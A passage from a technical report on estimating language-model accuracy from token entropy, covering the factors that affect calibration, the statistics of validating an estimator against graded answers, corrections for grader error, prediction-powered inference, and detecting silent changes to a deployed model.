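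These differences explain most of the apparent conflict about calibration, but post-training also improved discrimination. The AUROC of token probabilities rose in five of the six pairs, with the largest increase, from 0.56 to 0.73, in the 30-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the level of confidence and not how well it ranks answers. Post-training may make a model's probabilities less accurate without adjustment but more useful to an estimator that fits its own curve. Neither study tested whether slice-level estimates improve.

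### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models can answer with or without extended reasoning, so an operator can change the mode without changing the weights. Tao and colleagues compared the two modes for eight models. When they used token probability as the measure of confidence, the average ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in reasoning mode, and the average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Both measures improved for every model.

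Higher accuracy could account for nearly all of the improvement in ECE. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a gain in accuracy lowers ECE by the same amount unless confidence also changes. In reasoning mode, accuracy rose by an average of 21 points and ECE fell by 22. Part of the accuracy gain may be an artifact, because the researchers dropped responses that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Reasoning models were especially likely to run out, probably on harder questions. Higher accuracy does not raise AUROC in the same way, so reasoning probably did make the scores better at ranking answers.

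Mei and colleagues measured the stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort improved calibration on average across their benchmarks, although they conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Reasoning can help a model solve graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA, where raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. But it can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training. On SimpleQA, which asks for hard-to-recall facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more.

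Their other evidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But when every answer in a set is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so it rises whenever the model states more confidence on those questions, even if calibration over all questions improves.

The results are compatible if reasoning raises confidence on most questions but raises accuracy only on questions the model can work out. An estimator fitted at one level of reasoning effort could then be wrong at another, and its errors could differ between mathematics and factual recall.

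Base models had the opposite problem when they reasoned through the math problems in GSM8K. The most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but many chains of reasoning reached a different answer, so agreement was much lower than the accuracy of the most common answer.

Reasoning also changes where uncertainty shows up in a response. If a chain of reasoning ends by stating that the total is 12, the model gives the token "12" in the final answer a probability near 1, whether or not 12 is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, in a model with 8 billion parameters, higher confidence at the answer token went with correct answers when reasoning was off (+0.129) and with wrong answers when it was on (−0.176). This reversal did not appear at 32 billion parameters. For one model, the score for predicting correctness from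 entropy at the answer token ranged from 0.389, which is worse than chance, to 0.803, depending on the benchmark.

Using the whole chain of reasoning instead doesn't solve the problem. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested how well token probabilities at each step predict whether the final answer will be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at step 7. An average over all tokens combines these steps, so its relationship to accuracy may change with the length of the reasoning.

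### Model size

Tao and colleagues' results for Qwen3 without reasoning seem to show a strong effect of size on token probabilities:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1.7B | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 4B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 8B | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 32B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Accuracy again explains much of the trend in ECE. If these models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, or 0.83 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest, so the largest was better calibrated mainly because it got more answers right. AUROC generally rose with size, but the 8B model did worse than the 4B.

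Size had no clear effect on the calibration of base models that answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between these models' accuracy and their calibration error. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) altered trivia questions with typos, slang and other small changes. The AUROC of entropy was lower for larger Llama models, the opposite of the trend in Qwen3's AUROC. So whether a larger model has a more useful signal seems to depend on the task and the score.

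The typical level of entropy varies more regularly with model size. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave eight models opening passages of 20 to 150 tokens. For each passage length, they averaged the entropy of the next token over all the passages, and took the lowest average as the model's entropy floor. The models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the floor tended to be lower in larger ones, with a correlation of −0.85 between the floor and the logarithm of size. Exceptions included Mistral-7B, which had the second-lowest floor of the eight, and Qwen-7B, which had a higher floor than its size would suggest.

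If an operator refits the estimator for each model, a low entropy floor does no harm as long as entropy still varies with accuracy. *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) reports a case where it did not. Mean token entropy was about 0.35 nats in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and about 0.10 in one with 70 billion. Within each model, it hardly changed across three kinds of task. The largest model's accuracy on these tasks ranged from 100% to 17%, so an estimator based only on mean entropy would have given nearly the same figure for all three. Entropy was just as flat in the smaller models, so model size does not explain this failure. The test was probably tiny, since all the reported accuracies are consistent with six questions per task.

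Two models of similar total size can also differ in how many parameters they use for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion, whereas Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. Token probability had a higher AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Qwen3-32B (0.73 against 0.69) but a worse ECE (0.27 against 0.15). One pair of models is too little evidence for a general rule.

### Number format

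Operators often run a quantized model, a copy that stores its parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 per parameter shrinks Qwen3-8B from 15.3 to 3.8 gigabytes. The lower precision slightly changes the logits, and therefore every probability and entropy computed from them.

Ayadi and colleagues applied six quantization methods to Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For three of the smaller models, they measured how far quantization moved the next-token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

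KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the original model's distribution and q is the quantized model's, and the result is zero if the two are identical. The change was small at 4 bits, noticeably larger at 3 bits (especially in the smallest model), and substantial at 2 bits. On the altered trivia questions, some 4-bit copies of Llama 3 8B had a higher AUROC than the original.

Tao and colleagues also found small effects. Storing five Qwen3 models in an 8-bit format called FP8 changed the ECE and AUROC of token probabilities by at most 0.004. They tested two models with AWQ, the method that Ayadi and colleagues tested at 4 bits, and the largest change was 0.03. Quantization is easier to isolate than most of the other differences, because both copies of a model have the same original training. Moderate quantization therefore seems unlikely to cause large differences between models, although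 these studies did not fit an accuracy estimator before and after quantization.

### Temperature, prompt wording and vocabulary

Temperature can change entropy much more than moderate quantization does. For next-token probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 nats at a temperature of 1. It falls to 0.04 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.85 at 2. Software can record the probabilities before or after applying temperature, so two systems can report different entropies for the same model and text. Temperature also affects which tokens the model writes, so it can change accuracy too.

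*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) argues that token entropy fails in small models because they give nearly every token a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. In its example, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered D with an entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D really had a probability above 0.999, the chance of getting three answers other than D in five samples would be at most about one in 100 million. The entropy and the samples therefore probably came from different settings, and this mismatch may have made the small model look much more certain than it was.

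None of these studies isolates the effect of temperature on accuracy estimates for different models. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 1. Adjusting the temperature afterward can correct some overconfidence, but *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's token probabilities were still substantially worse calibrated than its stated confidence after this adjustment. Temperature is a plausible cause of differences between models, particularly if an operator runs them at different settings.

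*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about prompt wording. It tested whether a model's uncertainty depends on how someone phrases a question, such as asking who was British prime minister after Arthur Balfour or who succeeded Balfour in that office. The study compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases. Sampling across paraphrases gave uncertainty scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

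A model's uncertainty about one wording of a question is an imperfect measure of its uncertainty about the question itself. Cox and colleagues propose measuring what share of a model's total uncertainty comes from changes in wording. An operator could compute this share without graded answers, but Cox and colleagues did not test whether it predicts errors in accuracy estimates.

Mei and colleagues tried four ways of asking reasoning models for an answer and a confidence score, and found little difference in calibration. The chat format may matter more than the prompt wording. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own rather than the user's.

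The vocabulary could also affect entropy, because models split the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models each assign equal probability to 1947 and 1952 as the year of an event. If one model writes the year as a single token, that token has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the other writes one digit at a time, the entropy is 0.69 nats at the third digit and zero at the others. The sum and maximum are the same for both models, but the mean is 0.69 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

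Chakraborty and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to make models more comparable. One nat of entropy then becomes 0.096 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.084 for one of 150,000. This adjustment doesn't correct for differences in how models split a year or a name into tokens. Vocabulary could plausibly affect accuracy estimates, but none of these studies varied the vocabulary while keeping the rest of the model the same.

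### Why some models suit an estimator remains unknown

No one has shown that any of these factors predicts which models suit an entropy-based accuracy estimator. Phi-3.5-mini and Ministral-3 3B are both small chat models, but they had very different results in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests, so size alone can't explain the gap. How well a score ranks a model's individual answers may not be a good guide either. In Tao and colleagues' study, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.53 for Phi-3-mini, the predecessor of Phi-3.5-mini.

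To find a cause, researchers would need to fit the same estimator before and after a single change, such as DPO, and grade the same slices again each time. They would also need to repeat the experiment in several model families, because Llama, Qwen and Mistral responded differently to the same reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers usually do not publish their training details. This mostly limits such experiments to the few models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training.

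## Testing an estimator on the model it will monitor

Because no known property of a model predicts whether an accuracy estimator will work for it, an operator has to test the estimator on the model it will monitor. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that their estimator's results on science and mathematics benchmarks did not predict its results on chat requests, and they advise operators to validate it on both the target model and real traffic.

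The operator grades some of the model's answers, estimates accuracy without using those grades, and measures the difference between the estimate and the graded accuracy. The hard part is grading enough answers to tell a good estimator from one that came close by chance.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on validating AI measurements is general and mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, but the 2023 version remains in effect. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organizations measure performance under conditions similar to deployment, monitor the system in production and document how far the results generalize. It also recommends that they evaluate whether their metrics work. An accuracy estimator is one of these metrics, so an organization that follows the framework has to test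 the estimator as well as the model.

The framework's companion playbook is more specific. NIST's *Measure* suggests, among other actions, defining acceptable limits for performance, assessing whether measurements from one context hold in another, and recording metrics that the organization considered but did not use. Recording unused metrics makes it harder to try many statistics and report only the best.

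*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, calls validated methods for monitoring deployed models "nascent". It lists open problems, such as how to detect drift and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks, but sets no requirements. NIST also opened a draft on benchmark testing for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

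*Best Practice* (2026) gives the most detailed advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It advises evaluators to state their purpose first, tune and test on separate data, choose the number of questions with a power analysis, report intervals, and check any model grader against human judgments on a representative sample. The advice is for outside evaluators who test what a model can do, but the same rules make sense for testing an estimator.

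The network also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results hold in real-world conditions. The requirement is in a chapter for developers of the most advanced models, who can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The requirement doesn't cover how an operator should check an accuracy estimator.

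### The steps of a test

Some of the steps for testing an estimator come from official guidance, and others from published experiments. The rest are inferences from how estimators have failed.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Write down the decision the estimate will serve and the largest acceptable error | Official guidance on objectives and limits |
| Collect the target model's own answers under the settings to be deployed | Official guidance on settings; the need for the model's own answers is an inference |
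| Grade a random sample from each slice, including easy and hard slices | Official guidance on sample size; experiments on difficulty |
| Fit the estimator on some slices and test it on others | Experiments |
| Report the error on each slice with an interval | Official guidance on intervals; reporting by slice is an inference |
| Compare the estimator with a constant guess, response length alone and a threshold on one statistic | Experiments for length and the threshold; the constant guess is an inference |
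| Apply the pass mark without changing it | Official guidance on preregistration; its use for estimators is an inference |

How accurate an estimator must be to pass the test depends on the decision it will inform. For choosing which slices to send to human graders, it only needs to rank the slices correctly by accuracy. But if the operator will return to the previous model when accuracy drops below 80%, an estimate that is off by 10 points is too inaccurate to use. Preregistration means writing down and approving the test plan, including the pass mark, before collecting any results. An operator who sets the pass mark after seeing the errors can always choose one that the estimator meets.

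The answers used to test an estimator must come from the target model, because a detector that works on existing text may not recognize the model's own mistakes. The settings matter too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and advises evaluators to record the provider, sampling settings and reasoning effort.

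Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran Phi-3.5-mini on 500 mathematics problems at four temperatures. The same statistics remained the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the AUROC of mean entropy rose from 0.66–0.70 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.72–0.75 at 1.0. A statistic chosen at one temperature may therefore still work well at another, but the curve fitted to it may not. They recommend retraining the estimator whenever the serving configuration changes.

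The graded sample should include easy and hard slices, since their estimates were better when the fitting data mixed the two.

### How many answers to grade

For a slice with accuracy p, the number of random graded answers needed for a 95% margin of error d is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

At 70% accuracy and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

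| Margin of error | Grades per slice | Grades for 11 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 891 |
| 5 points | 323 | 3,553 |
| 3 points | 897 | 9,867 |
| 2.5 points | 1,291 | 14,201 |

An estimator's measured error is at least as uncertain as the graded accuracy used to calculate it. Suppose an estimator passes if its error is at most 5 points. It estimates an accuracy of 73%, and 323 graded answers give 70%. The measured error is 3 points, but its interval runs from −2 to 8, so the true error could be more than 5 points.

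A strict test passes a slice only if the whole interval lies within the mark. With 323 grades and a mark of 10 points, an estimator with no error would pass about 95% of the time. With a mark of 5 points, the operator would need 1,291 grades to give that estimator the same chance of passing.

Chance also inflates the measured MAE. If the operator grades 100 answers in each slice, even a perfect estimator will appear to have an MAE of about 3.7 points, because the graded accuracies differ from the true ones by that much on average. A pass mark for the MAE has to allow for this.

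Testing more slices makes it more likely that at least one will fail by bad luck. If each of 11 slices has a 5% chance of failing this way, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The operator should therefore decide in advance how many failed slices to accept, or use wider intervals.

To judge how well the estimator ranks slices, the operator needs many slices, and extra grades within each slice are a poor substitute. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test on 11 categories of chat requests, the estimates for Gemma 3 4B had a correlation of 0.79 with the grading model's scores. With 11 slices, the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.94. With 30 slices, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.60 to 0.90. The standard calculation converts r to

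z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(k − 3) for k slices. It assumes that the slices are independent, so dividing one category into three similar ones adds less information than the count suggests.

These calculations treat the graded answers as a sample from a larger body of requests. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and gives each its own uncertainty. An operator usually wants to know the accuracy on the wider population, because next week's requests will be different. Grading one answer to each of 325 questions is therefore better than grading five answers to each of 65.

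### Choosing among many statistics

An operator with grades for 11 slices could compute 17 statistics, correlate each with accuracy and keep the best, but this makes the estimator look better than it is. With 11 slices, even a statistic unrelated to accuracy has a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.60, positive or negative. If all 17 were unrelated to accuracy and independent of each other, the chance of at least one correlation that strong would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Entropy statistics overlap a great deal, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

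Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report how each of their 17 statistics correlates with the chat scores. For Qwen3 8B, the strongest correlation was −0.67, which would look convincing if they had tested only that statistic. Their full estimator, tested only on categories left out of the fitting, had a correlation of 0.54 for that model, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.86.

The operator can avoid this by choosing the statistic without looking at the test slice. With 11 slices, the operator sets one aside, uses the other ten to select a statistic and fit a curve, and then estimates the model's accuracy on the slice set aside. Repeating this for every slice gives 11 errors, each from a slice that was not used to select the statistic or fit the curve. If the operator then redesigns the estimator because the errors are too large, those slices are no longer a fair test, and the new version needs to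 be tested on new ones.

The international network suggests dividing evaluation data into three parts: a handful of questions for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test only. It calls these shares a rule of thumb because the absolute numbers matter more. If the estimator is meant for new kinds of requests, each slice should go entirely into either the tuning data or the test data. If every slice appears in both, the test shows only that the estimator works on familiar requests.

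The kind of task the fitting slices come from also matters. Summed entropy was one of the best statistics for Phi-3.5-mini on mathematics, but its correlation with the chat scores was only 0.14, compared with 0.91 for mean entropy. An operator who chose a statistic based on mathematics benchmarks would have picked one that was nearly useless for chat.

### What the estimator has to beat

A small error means little if a much simpler method does as well. The simplest method is to guess that each slice has the average accuracy of the others. If three slices have accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75%, the guesses are 72.5%, 70% and 67.5%, and the MAE is 5 points. An estimator with the same MAE on those slices is no improvement on this guess. Seifi and colleagues' fitted scores, for example, were no better calibrated than a constant guess.

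The next comparison is with response length, because longer answers tend to be wrong more often and model graders can favor length. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro fitted the same kind of estimator to length alone. For Phi-3.5-mini, the length estimator's correlation with the chat scores was 0.13, compared with 0.91 for the entropy profile, so length can't explain the entropy result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.75 for length and 0.89 for the entropy profile. With only 11 slices, the interval for length runs from about 0.27 to 0.93, so the evidence that entropy improves on length is much weaker for Llama.

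The operator should also try a threshold on a single statistic, as in average thresholded confidence (ATC). Across the combinations of benchmarks and models that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried, a threshold on maximum entropy had a median MAE of 8 points, compared with 13 for their fitted classifier. The classifier was more accurate for some models. For Phi-3.5-mini, its MAE was 3 points when they fitted it on one easy and one hard benchmark, compared with 6 for the threshold method. The threshold method's median MAE ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on which of the 17 statistics it used.

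### Errors in model-graded labels

The test depends on accurate grades. Grading is fairly reliable when it only requires matching a final answer to a reference. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro checked 1,000 of their model grader's verdicts on benchmark answers and found 99% agreement with human judgment. Their chat scores came from a single model grader, and they warn that an estimator trained on a biased grader's scores inherits the bias. RAND finds that existing model graders can disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields.

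If the grader marks answers as right or wrong, one can correct for its errors. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that it accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and θ the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the share of answers that the grader accepts:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

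θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 69% of all answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. The uncorrected figure is off by only one point here, but the error can be larger at other levels of accuracy. The same grader accepts 48% of answers on a slice with 40% accuracy and 83% on a slice with 90% accuracy, so a true difference of 50 points shrinks to 35. An estimator fitted to these uncorrected grades would also understate the differences between slices.

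People have to grade some of the same answers to estimate q₁ and q₀. At 70% accuracy, a random sample of 200 contains only about 60 wrong answers, so an estimated q₀ of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to move the corrected accuracy by 4 or 5 points. The correction is even less stable with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can become much wider when the denominator is small. If a grader accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.2, and a 2-point error in p becomes a 10-point error in the corrected accuracy.

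The same paper notes that an operator who reuses a correction for another target model must assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of both models' correct answers, but rejects 80% of model A's wrong answers and only 60% of model B's, because B's are more persuasive. If B's accuracy is 70%, the grader accepts 75% of its answers, and a correction based on A's error rates puts B's accuracy at 79%. An accurate estimator could then appear to fail on B because the corrected grades are wrong. The operator therefore needs human checks on each target model's answers, even when a model does most of the grading.

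### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

An estimator that gets the level wrong can still be useful if the operator keeps grading a few answers from each slice. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the estimator over all the ungraded answers and then adds the average error measured on a graded sample. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as

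θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the estimated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first average covers the N ungraded answers, and the second covers the n graded ones.

Suppose the estimator gives an average of 78% on 50,000 ungraded answers. In a random sample of 200 graded answers, it gives 76%, but only 70% are right. The estimator is 6 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 6 from 78 gives an estimate of 72% for the ungraded answers. This is above the sample's 70% because the estimator's average was 2 points lower on the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest of the traffic.

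If the estimator is 20 points too high on every answer, the first average is 20 points too high and the correction removes exactly 20 points. More complicated errors cancel on average too, as long as the graded sample is random and comes from the same traffic. A poor estimator then makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The correction also has to use graded answers that weren't used to train the estimator, unless the operator rotates the data so that no answer contributes to its own prediction.

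A useless estimator could still add noise. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ (average f on ungraded answers − average f on graded answers)

With a weight of zero, this is the ordinary graded average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no larger than that of the graded average. With a good weight and plenty of ungraded answers, the standard error is approximately

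√[θ(1 − θ)(1 − R²) / n]

where R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the estimator explains. For 200 graded answers at 70% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points without the estimator. If the estimator explains 30% of the variance, it falls to 2.7 points. One would need 286 graded answers to get that precision from grading alone.

Explaining 30% of the variance is a high standard for a logprob score. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, the score needs an AUROC of about 0.84 within the slice to meet it. The table shows how much variance the score would explain at other AUROC values, at 70% accuracy.

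| AUROC within the slice | Variance explained | Standard error with 200 grades | Grades needed without the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3% | 3.2 points | 205 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 3.1 points | 223 |
| 0.80 | 23% | 2.8 points | 260 |
| 0.90 | 41% | 2.5 points | 338 |

Many of the scores in the experiments on individual answers had AUROCs around 0.7 or lower, which would reduce the number of answers that need grading by at most a tenth. Discrimination matters more here than when the operator averages the estimator's outputs, because the graded sample already establishes the overall level of accuracy and the estimator can help only by showing which answers are more likely to be right.

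The gain can differ between slices for the same reason. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, choose separate weights for each slice and combine several signals, such as stated confidence and model graders' scores. If π is the share of the slice that people have graded, the gain in efficiency is

1 / [1 − (1 − π)R²]

For a slice of 1,000 answers with 200 graded and an R² of 0.3, the gain is 1.32, so the 200 grades are as informative as about 263 would be without the signals. When the signals don't predict correctness in a slice, the method shrinks their weights toward zero and relies on the grades.

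Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7 to 11 times in tests on eight benchmarks and three models. If the formula fully accounts for these gains, even the 2.7-fold gain requires signals that explain 63% of the variance. Model graders and comparisons with other models' answers may explain that much, but token probabilities usually don't.

The operator's choice of which answers to grade can bias the estimate. Answers that users complained about are more often wrong than other answers with the same entropy, so a correction based on complaints would make the estimate too low. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. An operator can grade more of the uncertain answers, but must then know each answer's chance of selection and weight it accordingly.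 *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual confidence interval becomes unreliable with few grades, and suggests the bootstrap, which builds the interval by repeatedly resampling the data.

PPI can also use a model grader's verdicts in place of the entropy-based estimate and correct them with human grades. But it can't correct the estimate for a slice where nobody has graded anything, because nobody can tell from ungraded data alone how accurate a model is there.

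### When the test fails

The operator can try another signal, such as the model's judgment of its own answer or agreement among several samples. What has worked for answers of similar length can guide the choice, but the operator still needs to test the new signal on slices that weren't used to reject the old one. Otherwise, trying one signal after another has the same problem as picking the best of 17 statistics.

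When several models do the same classification task, one can also pool their outputs. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model of how the classifiers' scores vary with the true label. With 20 to 100 labeled examples and 1,000 unlabeled ones, their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labeled examples alone. The method requires a fixed set of possible labels, so it would suit models that sort news articles into topics but not a model that writes open-ended replies. It also requires labeled data from the same source as the unlabeled data.

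An estimator that fails as a measure of accuracy may still help direct human graders. For Ministral-3 8B, the chat estimates had a correlation of only 0.38 with the grader's scores, but their AUROC for identifying the four worst categories was 0.82. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that about 5.5% of the 330 ways to choose four of the 11 categories would have done at least as well. An operator could use such a ranking to decide where to grade first, while still grading a few answers from every slice in case the ranking is wrong. For Ministral-3 3B, the AUROC was 0.25, so grading its lowest-ranked categories first would have been worse than choosing at random.

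If no signal passes, the operator should grade more answers or give no automatic estimate for that model. A dashboard that shows "not enough graded answers" for a slice is more useful than one that shows a precise figure with an unknown error.

### Does testing use up the savings?

Testing the estimator on every model requires the grading it was supposed to replace, which is a serious objection. For 11 slices and a margin of 5 points, the test takes 3,553 grades, the same number needed to measure those slices directly once. An operator who needs the figures only once is better off grading the answers than using the estimator.

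Testing an estimator saves grading only if the estimator passes and is then used repeatedly. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test on chat requests, four of the nine models had correlations whose intervals excluded zero. If that were the pass rate, an operator would do an average of 2.25 rounds of direct grading, one per model tested, for each model that passed. Using the estimator for weekly monitoring could save that much grading in less than a month. The pass rate would probably be lower for an operator who also needs the estimates to be at the right level, which those correlations don't measure.

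Some grading has to continue after the estimator passes the test, because the link between entropy and accuracy can change. Checking 81 answers per slice each week takes a quarter of the grading needed for a 5-point margin of error, and would reveal a large error in the estimate but not a small one. A new model or a change in settings requires another test, so frequent changes also reduce how much grading the estimator saves.

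Whether avoiding the remaining grading is worthwhile depends on the price of a grade. At the TikTok study's human rate, the 3,553 grades cost about $295. If an oncologist charging $500 an hour needed five minutes per answer, the same grades would cost about $148,000, and avoiding even a few rounds would justify the test. With a model grader at 1.4 cents per answer, they would cost about $50, or $2,600 a year for weekly grading. An operator who has found such a grader reliable when checked against people has little reason to build an entropy-based estimator for 11 slices. The case for building one is stronger with hundreds of slices, or when only experts can grade the answers.

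## Changes to a deployed model that undo the test

A test result applies to one model served in one way. An operator who uses the model through a provider's API only partly controls which model runs and how it is served. The provider can put a different model behind the same name, store the parameters with fewer bits, edit a hidden prompt or move the model to other hardware, often without telling anyone. An estimator that passed its test may therefore be using a different system's probabilities a few months later.

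### Detecting a change from a single token

Chauvin and colleagues devised logprob tracking, a cheap way to check for changes to a deployed model. A tester sends the prompt "x" several times, each time requesting one token of output with its logprobs, and compares the results with a set from another date.

Looking for exact matches would not work, because identical requests return slightly different logprobs. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Random sampling does not cause the differences, because the logprobs describe the distribution before the software draws a token from it. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each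 token's logprob fluctuated around an average.

The test therefore compares averages. For each of the m tokens that appear in either set, one takes its mean logprob in the first set, āᵢ, and in the second, b̄ᵢ. The statistic is the average gap:

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If three tokens have means of −0.20, −1.80 and −4.00 in the first set and −0.26, −1.60 and −4.10 in the second, the gaps are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.10, and S is 0.12. (A token that drops out of the returned list in one response gets the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher.)

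To test whether 0.12 exceeds ordinary fluctuation, a tester pools the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates S. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. When a service is noisy, random splits also produce large values of S, so the original value must be larger to raise an alarm.

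Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies, added random noise to the parameters of others, and set some parameters to zero in the rest. With ten responses from the original model and ten from the altered copy, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It and the methods they compared it with had much more trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices. One step of LoRA moved the parameters of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did.

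### Checking a service that returns only text

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, needs no logprobs. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues ran, one collects responses of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts on two dates and measures how often pairs of responses to the same prompt match, position by position. If the model is unchanged, a response from the first date should match one from the second date as often as it matches another from its own date. The statistic is

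match rate within date 1 + match rate within date 2 − 2 × match rate between dates

With match rates of 12% within each date and 9% between them, it is 0.06. It would be about zero for an unchanged model.

A third option is to repeat a benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared the accuracy on each one. In the table, AUROC is the chance that comparing a changed copy with the original model gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. The third column shows the smallest share of parameters removed at which each method reached an AUROC of at least 0.9. The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

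| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Smallest removal detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | 0.1% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 50% | $146 |

The AUROC intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantages of logprob tracking are its lower cost and its ability to detect small changes. The text comparison did poorly on this benchmark, which consists largely of subtle changes, but replacing one model with another would be easier to spot. The text comparison is also the only one of the three methods that needs neither logprobs nor questions with known answers.

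OpenAI tells developers to monitor a response field called the system fingerprint to detect changes in the company's backend. Anthropic lists the same field as always empty in the OpenAI-compatible version of Claude's API.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

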